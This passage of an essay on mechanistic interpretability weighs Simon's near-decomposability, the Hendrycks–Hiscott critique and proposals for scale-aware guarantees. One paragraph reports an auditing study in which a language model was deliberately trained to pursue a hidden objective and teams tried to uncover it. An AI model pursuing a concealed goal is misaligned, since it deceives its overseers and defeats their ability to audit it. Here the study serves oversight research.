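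Gauderis and colleagues stress that their theorems do not assume the principle. Readers who doubt it can use the special code in the hope that the principle holds. If it does not, the code is only less efficient than another would have been. The theorems remain valid, but that does not help a researcher who has compressed a network and still cannot understand its parts.

It is hard to say what would refute the principle, because someone may later find a way to explain what nobody understands today. In 2023, for example, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who then got better at solving positions that involved those concepts. The sample was small, but the experiment suggests that people can understand a concept even if it is unfamiliar at first.

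Gauderis and colleagues suggest that if compression with such a code fails, the network has no simpler interpretation. But compression might also fail because finding the best decomposition is intractable. A better test would set the standard in advance. Researchers could take a decomposition that has passed intervention tests, teach it to people, and ask them to predict how the model will respond to new inputs and to changes in its parts. If well-trained people with good tools still predicted most of the important behaviour badly, the weak form would look false for that model. Researchers would first have to agree on what counts as "most" and "important".

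### Rooms, cubicles and lamps

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gave a different account of when people can understand a complicated system. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts fall into groups, with strong interactions within each group and weak ones between groups. In his example, well-insulated walls divide a building into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperatures within each room soon even out, while differences between rooms last for days.

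In the short run, one can study each room almost as if the others did not exist. In the long run, a room affects the others only through its average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough. Simon considered this structure a major reason why people can understand complex systems at all. He also raised the possibility that the world looks hierarchical because people fail to notice what isn't hierarchical. The published record on circuits could be skewed in a similar way, since researchers mostly publish the ones they managed to work out.

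Compositional sparsity limits how many inputs each part has, whereas near-decomposability concerns which parts interact and how strongly. Suppose Simon's building has ten rooms with 100 cubicles each, and the air circulates so well that each cubicle's temperature depends directly on the other 99 in its room. Each cubicle has many inputs, but the building is still easy to describe room by room.

Suppose 1,000 lamps are each wired to two others chosen at random. Once a second, every lamp turns on if exactly one of its two inputs was on, and off otherwise. Each part is very simple, but if we divide the lamps at random into ten groups of 100, about 90% of the wires run between groups. A better division would reduce this share, but it would still be large. The interactions are also as strong as possible, because changing either input alone always changes the lamp. Switching a single lamp usually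 affects about two others a second later, then four, and after a dozen seconds roughly half of all the lamps differ from what they would have been. Designers of ciphers create this kind of spreading on purpose. Knowing how many lamps are on in a group barely helps us predict what any particular lamp will do next.

Simon expected near-decomposability in nature because, he argued, complex things form much faster when they can be assembled from stable intermediate parts. His example was a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Finding the combination blindly takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting. The safe with clicking dials closely resembles the staircase functions, which gradient descent learns quickly because each part gives its own signal.

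However, a dial that has clicked can stay where it is, while gradient descent keeps adjusting all the weights together, so parts that a network learned separately may come to depend on each other. In the social sciences, *Simon on complexity* (2013) calls Simon's view of social complexity significantly incomplete in light of later work on complex adaptive systems. It is best to measure near-decomposability in each network.

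### A million unrelated facts

Weak interaction doesn't guarantee a short description either. Suppose a network has stored a random four-digit code for each of a million people. Each fact is simple, and changing one doesn't affect the others. But each code takes about 13.3 bits, so the whole table takes about 1.7 megabytes, and no decomposition can make it shorter. Simon called a structure like this "its own simplest description", because no part of it can be inferred from any other.

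A reader could still understand this network quite well. Its whole method is to look up the person's code in a table, and anyone who needs a particular code can read the relevant row. The wiring diagram for the lamps takes only about 20,000 bits, less than a hundredth of the table, but it does little to help a reader predict what a particular lamp will do. The length of an explanation is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to use.

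Large language models are probably difficult to understand in both ways. They store many facts, and they also combine narrow rules, as in arithmetic. A long list of rules is manageable if each rule works independently. But if a rule's effect depends on which others are active, a reader has to consider combinations, and even 100 rules form 4,950 pairs.

### The case against mechanistic explanation

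Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that the field is wrong to rely on the assumption that a model reasons by steps people could grasp. They compare AI models to the weather and the brain, which are complex systems with huge numbers of components joined by weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists do not trace individual molecules, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron.

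Simon thought weak connections made a system understandable, but they can be an obstacle to understanding when their effects add up. Suppose that 10,000 connections can each shift a model's score for some answer by 0.001 in either direction. If the directions are random, the total shift is typically around 0.1, and a researcher can perhaps ignore it. If all the shifts are in the same direction, the total is 10, and an explanation that ignores these connections leaves out what determined the answer.

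Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from size. The weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, or about a kilobyte. An explanation that short would have to compress the model by a factor of around a billion. If that were possible, they say, engineers could probably have built a far simpler model instead.

This argument seems to set too high a standard for explanations. No engineer can hold an entire operating system in mind, but engineers still find faults by reading the relevant files. This works because programmers deliberately limit how one module can affect another, which makes the system nearly decomposable. The table of codes is far longer than a kilobyte, but its method can be stated in one sentence. Size matters much more when the parts interact strongly, because a reader then cannot safely ignore most of them.

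Their evidence from past research is harder to answer. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, hardly changed when researchers randomized some of the network's layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared on another dataset. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months on a circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model, then found that it worked less well when the format of the question changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders later did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, and the company gave research on them lower priority.

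Hendrycks and Hiscott go too far in concluding that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". When their essay appeared, the swap that changed a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento was already a success. About six months later, researchers correctly predicted a sparse transformer's mistake with long nested lists. But each result concerns a single behaviour, and the second required a specially trained network, so they do not yet refute the claim that the approach fails for large models as a whole.

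### Partial explanations and machine readers

One reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott is that people can answer a particular question about a model without understanding all of it. For example, an auditor checking whether a loan-assessment model uses the applicant's gender can concentrate on the routes from gender to the decision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a rough explanation may be enough to monitor or steer a model, while a guarantee about its behaviour may need a very precise one.

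In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a test of this kind of auditing. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other tools, while the team without this access failed. The successful teams could also search the training data, so it is unclear how much the autoencoders contributed. Still, the result shows that auditors can discover something important about a model without a full account of how it works.

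Partial explanations are less useful for proving that something is absent. An auditor who finds a route from gender to the decision has established a problem, but one who finds none can't rule it out, because the route may lie in the part of the model that the explanation leaves out. Hendrycks and Hiscott make the related point that summaries tend to drop unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The objection therefore applies mainly to guarantees that a fault is absent, and much less to the search for specific faults.

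Another reply is that a computer can read the network instead of a person. Within seconds, it can search a graph of a million parts for every route between two nodes, while a person would need years to read the graph. Mathematicians accept some proofs on a similar basis. The proof of the four-colour theorem involves far more cases than anyone would check by hand, so a program checks them, and people can examine the program.

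This works best when the question is precise and the program simple, as with "Does any route lead from this feature to that output?" The question "Is the model deceptive?" is vaguer, because somebody would first have to say what deception looks like in the graph. A language model could handle that question, but then people would have to trust another network they do not understand. In either case the reply gives up premise 5 as stated, because people would know that the model has some property without understanding the model. That may be enough for safety, but not for a scientist who wants to learn how the model solves a problem.

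### Explaining a network at several scales

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach, which they call representation engineering. It involves finding patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then strengthening or weakening them. But this approach does not by itself show what the broad patterns leave out. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose connecting coarse and fine descriptions so that a researcher could move between them and know how much detail each one loses.

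The idea comes from renormalisation, a family of methods physicists use to describe the same system at different levels of detail. To study a magnet, for instance, a physicist can replace each block of neighbouring atoms with a single combined value, work out how strongly the blocks influence each other, and repeat the process with larger blocks. Some influences grow at each step and others fade, so a few quantities may be enough to describe the magnet as a whole.

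For a neural network, researchers would start with a set of features, a behaviour they care about and an error they can tolerate. The method should return a smaller set of features, ranked by how much they matter for that behaviour, and a limit on the combined influence of the discarded features. Greenspan and colleagues give the example of a sparse autoencoder with one feature for scientists, which splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer when the dictionary grows. The single feature may be enough to predict whether a model will treat a text as scientific, but not whether it will name the right physicist.

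The most important part of the proposal is the limit on how much discarded detail can matter. Greenspan and colleagues call the property behind it separation of scales, which means that once we know the coarse features, changes in the fine details can alter the chosen behaviour by no more than a fixed amount. Simon's room thermometer works for much the same reason. If researchers could prove such a limit for a large model, that would answer the worry about unusual cases, because even a rare combination of small effects could not exceed it.

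So far this is a research programme. Greenspan and colleagues leave to future work a toy model with a known hierarchy and a general tool to replace sparse autoencoders. They also do not know which scale to use. Physicists can order the details of a system by distance or energy. For a language model, the candidates include the length of the text and the size of the variations in the model's activations, and these might order the details differently. Greenspan and colleagues warn that some features may appear to fade as the description becomes coarser but still change the large-scale behaviour. They also expect that guarantees that hold in idealised cases may weaken in realistic ones.

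In the decomposition of a small language model into about ten thousand parts, an adversary did far more damage than random disturbances, which shows how demanding such a guarantee would be. We may therefore be able to establish a limit that holds for typical disturbances long before one that holds for all of them. For a network wired like the 1,000 lamps, we couldn't establish even the weaker limit, because any detail we discarded would soon affect half the system.
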